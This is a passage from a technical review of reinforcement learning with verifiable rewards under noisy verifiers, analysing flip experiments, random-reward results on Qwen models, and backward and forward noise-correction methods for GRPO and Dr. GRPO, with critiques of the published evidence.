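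Lv and colleagues report peak scores during training, which makes unstable runs look better than they are. The 150 updates they plot also cover at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so the model had little chance to learn the wrong thing about any particular question.

Lv and colleagues argued, without testing it, that flips of single responses would only slow convergence and would hardly affect the final score. But Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested both kinds of flip and found that flips of single responses did more damage.

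The experiments trained two models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with three unit tests per task and groups of 16 responses. The reward was the share of tests passed. Three noise schemes, each with a flip rate of 10%, inverted the test results for a whole group, for one response, or for one test on one response. The table gives the best validation reward under each scheme.

| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
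|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole groups | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Single responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The differences are a few points, and the lower two rows rest on one or two runs each, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect them. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the flip rate is ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε) times the clean one. With 10% flips, the average update is 80% of its clean size at every success probability, which is the constant slowdown that the slogan "rate, not fate" suggests.

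Flipping the verdicts on individual responses changes both their order within a group and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 responses are correct, flipping the whole group's verdicts rejects them all, but the advantages remain zero, so the flip has no effect. Independent flips at 10% reject at least one response with probability 81%, and if only one is rejected, that correct response gets an advantage of about −3.9. The factor R reduces the average update to 62% of its clean size when p = 0.9, and to 26% when p = 0.99.

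So the experiments with whole-group flips provide little evidence about how much random error a policy can tolerate when the verifier judges each response separately. A wrong answer key also affects a whole group at once, but it stays wrong each time the prompt returns, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time.

They also measured how the damage grows with the rate of whole-group flips. For Qwen3 8B, which started at 0.487, the average reward at two fixed points late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The validation set has only 90 problems, so losses of a point or two could easily go unnoticed at the lower rates. The 95% interval for the difference between a 20% flip rate and no noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

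Their experiment could not show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each type of error, they used a single random draw to decide whether it occurred throughout a group. If only one type occurred, all the rewards in the group became equal and every advantage was zero, while if both occurred, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged.

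### Do more samples close the gap?

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a study presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, tested the claim that noise only slows training. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K for one pass over the data. They covered every combination of false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, with 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt and one run per setting. More responses improved accuracy at every noise level but didn't remove the accuracy gap between noise levels, and the study concludes that extra compute cannot make up for a poor verifier.

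That conclusion goes further than the data. In the formula fitted to the larger model's results, doubling the number of responses adds 3.4 points, while false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.4 each subtract about 18. For that verifier J is 0.2, so at p = 0.5 it requires 1/0.2², or 25, times as many responses as an error-free verifier. The main experiment increased the number only fourfold, so the theory predicts a remaining gap. Even with unlimited responses, the average update would be a fifth of its size under an error-free verifier, and the number of updates was fixed.

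An appendix to the study reports results for 4 to 64 responses per prompt, and these point the other way. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 64 responses and 30% of verdicts flipped than with 4 responses and clean verdicts. The smaller model also did better with 64 responses than with 4 clean ones, even with 40% of verdicts flipped. More compute can therefore make up for some of the harm from noise, though a clean verifier with 64 responses would presumably do better still.

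The training reward levelled off well before the end of the pass at every noise level, which favors a lasting loss. But a 1/t tail also looks flat, and noise compresses the reward curve by a factor of J, which makes slow progress harder to see. According to the appendix, runs with high error rates also took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy.

The study also reports that false negatives do more harm than false positives, and that a moderate rate of false positives helps. But its fitted formula shows little difference between the two. It predicts that the best verifier with only false positives beats a perfect one by 8.5 points, and that the best with only false negatives beats it by 7.9. The formula probably fits badly near zero noise, since it predicts a gain of about 8 points from either kind of error, and one run per setting is too few to establish a 0.6-point difference.

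### Slower, or worse for good?

With a fixed training budget, a model that learns more slowly also ends with a lower score, so most of these experiments can't show whether errors only slow training or also lower the level it can eventually reach. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* has the cleanest test of this, with models trained for up to 500 steps on arithmetic problems newly generated at each step. With an error-free verifier, their reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors only delayed training in this setup, except that an OLMo model ended lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. False negatives are the errors that produce the slow 1/t tail, so that model may also have just needed more steps.

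With a KL penalty, noise permanently lowers the endpoint, because it has the same effect on the best policy as raising the penalty coefficient β to β/J. The workshop study used a penalty of 0.01, so small that this shift probably explains little of its gap at moderate noise. The studies by Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues used no KL penalty.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a response's probability more than a set limit, typically 20%, from its value at sampling time. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has no effect on the average update when each update is small compared with this limit. In practice, training often makes several updates from one batch, so probabilities can cross the limit and clipping can change the average update.

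Plesner and colleagues show that in that case, under whole-group flips, the average objective is 1 − 2ε times the clean one plus a term that penalizes probabilities outside the clipping range. This term remains even at ε = 0.5, where everything else cancels. Noise combined with clipping therefore pulls the policy back toward the version that produced the samples, which may keep noisy runs stable. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the lack of clipping explains part of the losses of up to 30.7 points that El Mansouri and colleagues report.

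The effect of noise depends on the model in a way the theory doesn't explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in a run where J averaged 0.4, although the theory predicts that training should only have slowed. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, and Llama did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards. A low success rate increases the number of extra samples needed to offset false positives, which may partly explain the collapse. In a single run by Plesner and colleagues on programming tasks, the same Llama model peaked at 0.651 with 10% whole-group flips, against 0.658 without noise. In both cases, it later lost much of its gain.

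### Why results on Qwen models need a control

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve even when the verdicts contain no information. The random-reward results described earlier come from Shao and colleagues (2025). Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a co-author, gives early figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

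| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +24.6 |
| Only answers that match a wrong label | +21.2 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | +19.8 |
| Random | +15.8 |

The gain from wrong labels is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory, because a verifier that rewards only wrong answers has a negative J.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reply that such findings rest on contaminated data, apparently meaning that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang built labels from a model's wrong answers, 16.4% were in fact correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In their experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, dropping 9.0 points on MATH-500 when every label was wrong. This weakens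 the claim that wrong labels are harmless, but it doesn't explain the gains from purely random rewards.

Promptfoo's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Makes Models Faster, Not Smarter* recommends comparing the real run with a control in which the same model trains on random rewards with the same acceptance rate as the real verifier. The J = 0 runs in the noise experiments come close to this control. Rad and colleagues saw almost no gain in theirs. With 50% of verdicts flipped, the Qwen3 8B runs by Plesner and colleagues ended below their starting point on average, and the run by Lv and colleagues collapsed. Most of the improvement in these experiments therefore depended on informative verdicts.

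As another control, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Checking answers with a clean verifier gave a peak only 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward did, and flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions reduced that advantage to 1.8 points. The flips therefore removed about two thirds of what checking answers had added, although that loss looks small compared with the climb from 5%.

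## How do noise-corrected objectives work?

Noise-corrected objectives give the verifier's accepts and rejects new values, chosen so that the average update points in the same direction as it would under a perfect verifier. The idea comes from classification, where *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) named two versions of it. Backward correction undoes the label flips in the training signal. Forward correction leaves the signal unchanged and adds the flips to the classifier's predictions before comparing them with the noisy labels. Cai and colleagues brought both names to language-model training.

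### Inverting the channel

A verifier returns one of two verdicts, so there are two values to choose, u for accept and v for reject. The verdicts on a correct response should average 1, and the verdicts on a wrong one should average 0:

(1 − ρ−)·u + ρ−·v = 1

ρ+·u + (1 − ρ+)·v = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J·(u − v) = 1, so an accept has to be worth 1/J more than a reject. The second equation then gives v = −ρ+/J and u = (1 − ρ+)/J. Both values fit one formula, the backward correction:

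r̂ = (r~ − ρ+)/J

This is the estimator that Natarajan and colleagues derived in 2013, with a reward in place of the loss. For ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong response averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, because the penalties for rejected wrong responses cancel the rewards for accepted ones on average.

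The corrected reward equals the true reward only on average. For a correct response, the verdict has variance ρ−(1 − ρ−), and dividing by J multiplies that variance by 1/J². The corrected reward therefore has variance ρ−(1 − ρ−)/J² for a correct response and ρ+(1 − ρ+)/J² for a wrong one. Both variances would be zero with a perfect verifier.

| ρ+ / ρ− | J | Accept | Reject | Added variance, correct | Added variance, wrong |
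|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0.104 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.336 / 0.162 | 0.50 | 1.32 | −0.67 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.30 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 25 | 24 |

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured the rates in the first and third rows on MATH-500, for a rule-based checker and a language-model verifier. The last two rows use the heaviest noise that El Mansouri and colleagues simulated. For comparison, a true reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 across responses.

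Wang and colleagues, who first used the correction in reinforcement learning, proved that the variance of the corrected reward is at most 4/J² when rewards lie between 0 and 1. When there are only two verdicts, the two corrected values are 1/J apart, so the variance can't exceed 1/(4J²), a sixteenth of that bound. The variance can grow without limit as J approaches 0, and at J = 0 the two equations have no solution.

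The correction increases the variance but loses no information. It widens the average gap between the verdicts on correct and wrong responses from J to 1, and it scales up the random part by the same factor, 1/J. Telling a good response from a bad one therefore takes as many samples as it did before the correction.

Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the raw and corrected rewards, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Patrini and colleagues similarly suggest blending the table of flip probabilities with that of a perfect verifier before inverting it. With two verdicts, either mixture only moves the gap between the accept and reject rewards from 1/J back toward 1.

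### The forward correction

The forward correction for policy gradients, as Cai and colleagues describe it, reweights the terms ∇ log π(y | x) so that the expected update lines up with the clean gradient, and it needs only the false-negative rate. Such weights are easy to find. Ask only that the weights average to zero on a correct response:

(1 − ρ−)·w(accept) + ρ−·w(reject) = 0

The false-positive rate doesn't appear, because a correct response can't be a false positive. One solution is

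w(accept) = ρ−

w(reject) = −(1 − ρ−)

On a wrong response, these weights average ρ+ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−), which simplifies to −J. The expected weight is therefore 0 for a correct response and −J for a wrong one, which equals J·(r* − 1) in both cases. Because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, the constant −J drops out of the expected gradient, leaving J times the true gradient. With the running example's rates, an accept gets a weight of +0.2 and a reject gets −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct responses and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones.

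The forward method never divides by J, so its weights stay between −1 and 1 however noisy the verifier is. In the classification experiments by Patrini and colleagues, it did better than the backward method, and they think avoiding the inversion was an important reason. But its guarantee is weaker. In classification, the guarantee covers only the best classifier, not the loss of every classifier reached during training. In the policy-gradient version, it covers the direction of the update but not its size.

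There is something odd about this result, though. The raw verdict also gives an expected update of J times the true gradient. The two weights can be written together as

w = r~ − (1 − ρ−)

which is the raw verdict minus a constant, namely the acceptance rate of a perfect policy. On average, then, the forward correction corrects nothing. It is ordinary policy-gradient training with a particular fixed baseline, and any other constant would give the same average direction.

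The baseline does affect how much individual updates vary. It works well when the policy is nearly always right, because the verifier then accepts close to 1 − ρ− of its responses, but it works poorly on hard prompts. With the running rates and a success probability of 0.1, the average squared weight is 0.54, compared with 0.14 when the weights are deviations from the true mean verdict, so updates are nearly four times as noisy. At a success probability of 0.9, the two averages differ by only 2.5%.

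The fixed baseline also matters when every response in a group gets the same verdict. On that hard prompt, the verifier rejects all eight responses in 23% of groups. In those groups, subtracting the group mean leaves the policy unchanged, whereas the forward weights lower the probability of all eight responses.

### A shift and a stretch

Any rule that gives one fixed value to accepts and another to rejects has the form a + b·r~, since two points determine a line. So if the same error rates apply to every prompt, such a rule can only shift and scale the reward. The backward correction scales it by 1/J, and the forward correction doesn't scale it. Subtracting a group mean then removes any shift.

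If Dr. GRPO applies the forward correction's weights before subtracting the mean, training is therefore identical to uncorrected training. To have any effect, the weights must replace the centred advantages or be applied after the mean is subtracted.

In Dr. GRPO, the backward correction keeps its factor of 1/J, which makes the average update equal to its clean value. Without a KL penalty, multiplying the learning rate by 1/J would have the same effect for plain gradient steps. With a penalty, the correction restores the clean optimum, as does the earlier remedy of multiplying β by J.

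The optimizer can also remove the change in step size. El Mansouri and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's gradient, so a constant factor on the whole gradient nearly cancels. With β at zero, the correction should therefore do almost nothing. With their β of 0.01, it should behave much like lowering β to 0.007 at J = 0.7 and to 0.001 at J = 0.1.

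The correction was needed in classification because the shift matters there. A classifier trained on noisy labels calls an example positive when the probability that its noisy label is positive exceeds one half. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.1 and 0.2, that happens when the probability that the true label is positive exceeds (0.5 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 57%, so unequal error rates move the decision boundary. Natarajan and colleagues' second method moves it back by weighting mistakes on positive and negative labels differently, in this case by 0.55 and 0.45. A policy gradient has no such boundary because it compares responses with one another.

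The shift can matter in other kinds of reinforcement learning too. Wang and colleagues worked with control tasks and Atari games, in which rewards arrive throughout an episode. If a faulty sensor rewards 10% of the steps that should earn nothing, an agent that can prolong the episode has an incentive to do so. A language model that gets a single reward at the end of its response does not have this incentive.

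More than two reward levels also give the correction real work to do. Suppose a programming verifier awards 0, 0.5 or 1, and these errors occur:

- It reports half-right programs as fully right 40% of the time.
- It gives fully right programs a 0 in 40% of cases, because they run slowly and time out.
- It judges everything else correctly.

Half-right programs then average 0.7 and fully right ones average 0.6, so raw rewards favor the worse programs even though the verifier reports every level correctly at least 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues extend the correction to this case by inverting the larger table of flip probabilities. Here the correction replaces the three observed rewards with 0, −0.28 and 1.67, which returns the averages for half-right and fully right programs to 0.5 and 1. Shifting and stretching the original rewards could not do this.

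### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Multiplying the rewards by 1/J multiplies the group's standard deviation by 1/|J|, so GRPO cancels the size of the factor when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that only the factor's sign remains. The table shows this for a group in which the verifier accepts two of eight responses, again with rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Reward and divisor | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
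|---|---|---|
| Raw, no division (Dr. GRPO) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Backward-corrected, no division | +1.07 | −0.36 |
| Raw, own standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Backward-corrected, own standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Backward-corrected, estimated true standard deviation | +2.27 | −0.76 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same algorithm, so any difference in accuracy between two such runs is due to chance. The cancellation happens within each prompt's group, so giving every prompt its own error rates would not help either, except on prompts where J is negative.

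The last row is the remedy of El Mansouri and colleagues. They keep the corrected reward but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. The variance of the corrected reward is the true variance plus the added variance from the flips:

Var(r̂) = p(1 − p) + [p·ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)·ρ+(1 − ρ+)]/J²

Subtracting the second term leaves the true variance, p(1 − p). That term contains the unknown success probability p, so they substitute the group's mean corrected reward r̄, whose expected value is p. With s² for the sample variance of the corrected rewards in the group, the estimate is

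Z = s² − [r̄·ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄)·ρ+(1 − ρ+)]/J²

With binary verdicts this simplifies. If m is the fraction of the G responses that the verifier accepts, then

Z = r̄(1 − r̄) + m(1 − m)/((G − 1)J²)

Z is mostly the variance of a true reward with success probability r̄. The rest is a small-sample term that vanishes as the group grows. In the example, r̄ is 0.214 and Z is 0.223, so the divisor is 0.472.

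Their full procedure has six steps:

1. Measure ρ+ and ρ− on a held-out fifth of the training problems.
2. Sample a group of responses for each remaining prompt (five in their experiments) and collect the verdicts. If the verifier returns a continuous score, count a positive score as an accept.
3. Replace each verdict with (r~ − ρ+)/J.
4. Subtract the group mean of these corrected rewards.
5. For GRPO, divide by √Z. For Dr. GRPO, skip this step.
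6. Update the policy, with the usual KL penalty.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction applies only to the reward, while in GRPO it applies to both the reward and the divisor. Cai and colleagues implement their backward and forward corrections as small hooks in a GRPO pipeline. The backward hook adjusts the reward, and the forward hook adjusts the weight on ∇ log π. A backward hook has no effect if the pipeline still standardises the corrected rewards within each group.

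### When the variance estimate goes negative

Z equals the true variance on average, but the update uses 1/√Z, whose average is not 1/σ. At moderate noise, this mismatch has little effect. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, groups of five and a success probability of one half, noise reduces GRPO's average update to 70% of its noise-free size, and dividing by √Z brings it back to 101%.

With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the method becomes fragile. If the verifier accepts four of five responses, the estimated success probability r̄ is 1.67 and Z is −0.67, which has no real square root. If it accepts one of five, Z is exactly 0. El Mansouri and colleagues replace any value below a small positive constant ε with ε. This prevents an error but makes the divisor tiny, so the groups with the least trustworthy estimates produce the largest updates. At a success probability of one half, 32% of groups contain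 both accepts and rejects and have Z replaced by ε. The average update would then be about 1.8 times its clean size with ε = 0.01, and about 14 times with ε = 0.0001. Limiting the length of the gradient, as they do, would prevent some of this increase.

Their GRPO simulation used rates of 0.2 and 0.1, which keep Z positive in every mixed group of five. But the two reward models they used as verifiers in their GRPO experiments on mathematics had estimated rates of 0.216 and 0.324 for one and 0.020 and 0.392 for the other. With either pair, Z is negative whenever the verifier accepts four of five responses. Larger groups would help, as would switching to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't require an estimate of the variance. Capping r̄ just below 1 would also help but would introduce some bias.

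### When the rates are wrong

In practice the correction uses estimated rates, ρ̂+ and ρ̂−, and their index Ĵ = 1 − ρ̂+ − ρ̂−. The corrected reward then averages

E[r̂ | r*] = (ρ+ − ρ̂+)/Ĵ + (J/Ĵ)·r*

The first term is the same for correct and wrong responses, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The second term multiplies the update by J/Ĵ. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their bound on how much each update improves the policy. They show that a wrong estimate only rescales the divisor in that bound.

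For Dr. GRPO, then, only the sum of the two estimates matters. Swapping the rates in the running example, by entering 0.2 for false positives and 0.1 for false negatives, still gives exactly the right average update. The swap does affect GRPO with the variance estimate, because Z depends on each rate separately. In a group of five responses, it makes updates 58% too large when the verifier accepts one and 37% too small when it accepts four.

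How much an error in the sum matters depends on J. The table gives J/Ĵ when both estimates are off by the same amount.

| Error in each estimate | True rates 0.1 and 0.2 | True rates 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 too low | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 too high | 1.13 | 5 |
| 0.06 too high | 1.21 | −5 |

In the bottom right cell, Ĵ is −0.02 while J is 0.1. The correction reverses every update and makes it five times too large, so the policy is trained to give wrong answers. GRPO's division would remove the factor of five but not the minus sign. Uncorrected training can't fail this way, because updates from raw verdicts go in the right direction whenever J is positive. With a very noisy verifier, the backward correction can do more harm than the noise it is meant to remove.

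The forward correction avoids this risk because a wrong value of ρ− only moves its baseline. Even estimating ρ− as 0.9 instead of 0.2 would leave the average update direction unchanged, though individual updates would vary more on easy prompts and less on hard ones. The average direction stays exactly the same only without clipping, because moving the baseline changes the sign of some weights and therefore which updates clipping stops.

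Only the backward correction can work with a verifier whose true J is negative, provided the estimated J is also negative. With ρ+ = 0.6 and ρ− = 0.5, an accept becomes −4 and a reject becomes +6, so correct responses again average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction swaps the order of the verdicts and widens the gap between them. The forward weights keep the original order, so training with them would push the policy toward wrong responses.

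A wrong answer key creates this situation on individual prompts. Zhu and Kang object that both corrections assume independent errors and accurate rates, whereas annotation errors depend on the question. Suppose the keys are wrong on a tenth of the prompts and the overall estimate is J = 0.7. The backward correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1/0.7, which makes all the updates 43% larger, including the reversed ones on the mislabeled prompts.

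## Do the corrections help when they are tried?

Corrected runs beat uncorrected ones in almost every published test with random errors, sometimes by more than ten points. The reason is less clear, because the backward correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies the advantages by 1/J. Several corrected runs also did better than runs trained with a perfect verifier, and removing noise cannot explain that.

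### Known flips and real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues first used error rates they set themselves. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, flipped the true verdicts at random, and scored the trained models on 1,319 test problems with a clean checker. Each run made ten passes over the training problems, with a KL weight of 0.01 and no clipping of probability ratios. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

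| ρ+ / ρ− | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4 / 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helps in all ten comparisons. Qwen's gain grows with the noise, from 0.7 to 8.0 points. Llama gains 10 to 16 points at the three lower noise levels but only about 4 at the two highest.

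Three larger models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, also did better with the correction. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gained between 3.6 and 6.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than a point, but it had lost only 0.2 points even at verifier error rates of 0.3 and 0.4. With the correction, Qwen3-4B still reached only 31.6% at those rates, compared with 52.2% without noise.

A second set of experiments replaced the artificial flips with pretrained reward models, and the correction used error rates estimated on a calibration set. These tests are closer to practice because a reward model's mistakes probably depend on what the response contains. The table gives accuracy before and after correction, again with Dr. GRPO. APPS is a set of programming problems.

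| Task and reward model | Estimated ρ+ / ρ− | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 / 0.324 | 72.61 → 74.88 | 63.98 → 68.50 |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 / 0.392 | 70.90 → 73.20 | 52.52 → 59.21 |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 / 0.233 | 9.01 → 10.50 | 8.55 → 8.68 |

The best gain is 6.7 points, in mathematics. On code, the gains are 1.5 and 0.13 points, and the smaller amounts to five of the 3,765 test problems.

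All these runs used a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. The GRPO experiments on Qwen3-0.6B show how large chance differences can be, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the backward correction. The first two columns below are therefore two runs of the same algorithm.

| Source of verdicts | Raw reward | Corrected, own standard deviation | Corrected, estimated true standard deviation |
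|---|---|---|---|
| Flips at 0.2 / 0.1 | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The two equivalent runs differ by as much as 3.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret that drop as confirmation that correcting the reward alone is not enough, but by their own algebra, that correction should change nothing. The full method, in the last column, beats the raw reward by 2.2 to 2.8 points in all three comparisons, but each gain is smaller than the largest gap between the equivalent runs. The large Llama gains under Dr. GRPO are harder to attribute to chance.

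### Errors that depend on format

Cai and colleagues report that both their corrections beat uncorrected training across several mathematics models and benchmarks, and that the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Uncorrected noise could also damage skills outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a drop from 73.9 to 43.9 for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-C, a test of grade-school science questions.

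In one experiment, Cai and colleagues departed from the channel model by making false negatives depend on the answer's format. During training, a small language model rechecked about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to provide a running estimate of the false-negative rate for the forward correction. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrected run scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the improvement over the rule-based reward was smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

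The gain of 10.8 points is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The correction uses only the overall rate of false rejections. It has no information about which formats the checker wrongly rejects, so it cannot give correct answers in those formats the credit they deserve.

### What do the gains measure?

A perfect correction would restore the average update of a perfect verifier but add some random variation, so a corrected run should at best match a noiseless one. Llama-3.2-1B beat its noiseless run at three of the five noise levels, reaching 71.04% at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 65.69% without noise. It also reached 68.50% with a corrected reward model that gets about a quarter of responses wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, helping the model generalize better. At least five points of the gain at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 must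 come from something besides removing noise, such as a better training setup or luck.

One way the factor 1/J could help is by weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward. This should hardly matter according to the formula for the best policy on a single prompt. Even without this factor, at J = 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 lets the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real update changes the model's behavior on many prompts at once, so the penalty may restrain training more than the formula implies.

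The factor could also change the step size. Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after GRPO normalizes the group's rewards, so the normalization doesn't cancel them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the result as "effectively a change in learning rate", which is exactly true for a constant factor under plain gradient descent.

El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, which cancels a constant factor in the gradients, but they also capped the length of each gradient at 1 before AdamW processed it. Multiplying the gradients by 1/J makes more of them reach the cap. An unusually large gradient then counts for less relative to an ordinary one, which might stabilize a run that has no other safeguard.

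Clipping is the usual safeguard, and El Mansouri and colleagues tested whether its absence explained their gains. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 updates under four clipping limits. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy without and with the correction.

| Limits on the probability ratio | ρ+ 0.1, ρ− 0.2 | ρ+ 0.2, ρ− 0.3 | ρ+ 0.3, ρ− 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.30 → 58.01 | 47.04 → 52.78 | 41.77 → 47.40 |
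| −20% to +20% | 56.95 → 60.95 | 53.79 → 58.81 | 48.52 → 56.18 |
| −20% to +28% | 57.40 → 59.64 | 52.80 → 57.75 | 47.75 → 54.77 |
| −10% to +15% | 50.29 → 51.35 | 43.59 → 44.35 | 34.36 → 33.13 |

Clipping at the ordinary 20% limit without the correction helped about as much as the correction did without clipping. Part of the damage that the main experiments attribute to noise therefore probably comes from training without clipping. But the correction still added 4.0 to 7.7 points under the 20% limit, so the lack of clipping doesn't explain all of the damage. Under the tightest limits the gain nearly vanished, and at the heaviest noise it became a small loss. This would fit the correction working by increasing the step size, because tight clipping stops a larger step from moving the policy any further. The ablation was also short. When it ended, the models trained without clipping or correction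 were still 6 to 9 points below their scores after ten passes, so a method that only sped up learning could appear to improve the final score.

The experiments lack a simple control, an uncorrected run with retuned settings. For Dr. GRPO with AdamW, the algebra gives the settings that should reproduce the corrected run. The learning rate stays the same, and both β and the cap on gradient length are multiplied by J, which makes them 0.005 and 0.5 at J = 0.5. Every update is then the same apart from rounding and a tiny constant inside AdamW, so in this setting the backward correction is a rule for choosing two hyperparameters.

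Setting the multiplier to J could still be a good rule. One way to test it would be to try a range of multipliers at each noise level and see whether accuracy peaks near the true J. Another would be to try the same multipliers with clean verdicts. If a multiplier of 0.7 raised noiseless Llama from 65.69% to about 71%, the gain would come from a better training setup, since there would be no noise to correct. El Mansouri and colleagues report neither experiment.

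This objection doesn't apply to their GRPO method, which changes the relative weight of different prompts and so can't be reproduced with one multiplier. But that method's gains are hard to tell from chance.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang studied a kind of error that no change of step size could fix. They started from the wrong labels used in the random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues: answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. Of 20 labels they examined by hand, 8 turned out to be correct. Their procedure for removing such labels had four steps:

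1. Ask GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem.
2. Compare the supposedly wrong label with those answers, using a symbolic checker.
3. Have GPT-5 judge the labels that still counted as wrong.
4. Inspect 100 of the judgments by hand, add any error patterns to the judge's instructions, and repeat with a new sample.

The last sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Removing the 16.4% of labels that were correct left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

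Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. When every key was wrong, the loss was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American school competitions, close to the 9.0 points on MATH-500. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The average loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 when 100% were.

A wrong answer key violates the channel's assumptions because it rejects correct answers every time the problem comes up, so the false-negative rate ρ− on that problem is 1. If a quarter of the policy's wrong answers match the key, the false-positive rate ρ+ is 0.25 and J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− is −0.25.

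Pooling the problems hides this. Suppose half the keys are wrong and the policy solves 40% of the problems in each half. Over all its responses, ρ− is 0.5 and ρ+ is 0.125, so J is 0.375, and the theory of random errors predicts slow but steady progress. But a policy that could learn every problem separately would end up giving the keyed answer to each one, whether right or wrong. The verifier would then accept every response, with ρ− = 0, ρ+ = 1 and J = 0. The rates measured at the start would no longer hold, even though the verifier and the keys had not changed.

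The damage from a wrong label depends on whether the policy can produce the answer it specifies. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* starts from the premise that a label influences training only if the current policy can produce responses that match it. Labels taken from the model's own mistakes are easy to match. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with right ones, and that the policy's responses became less varied. The trained model beat the untrained one with a single attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several.

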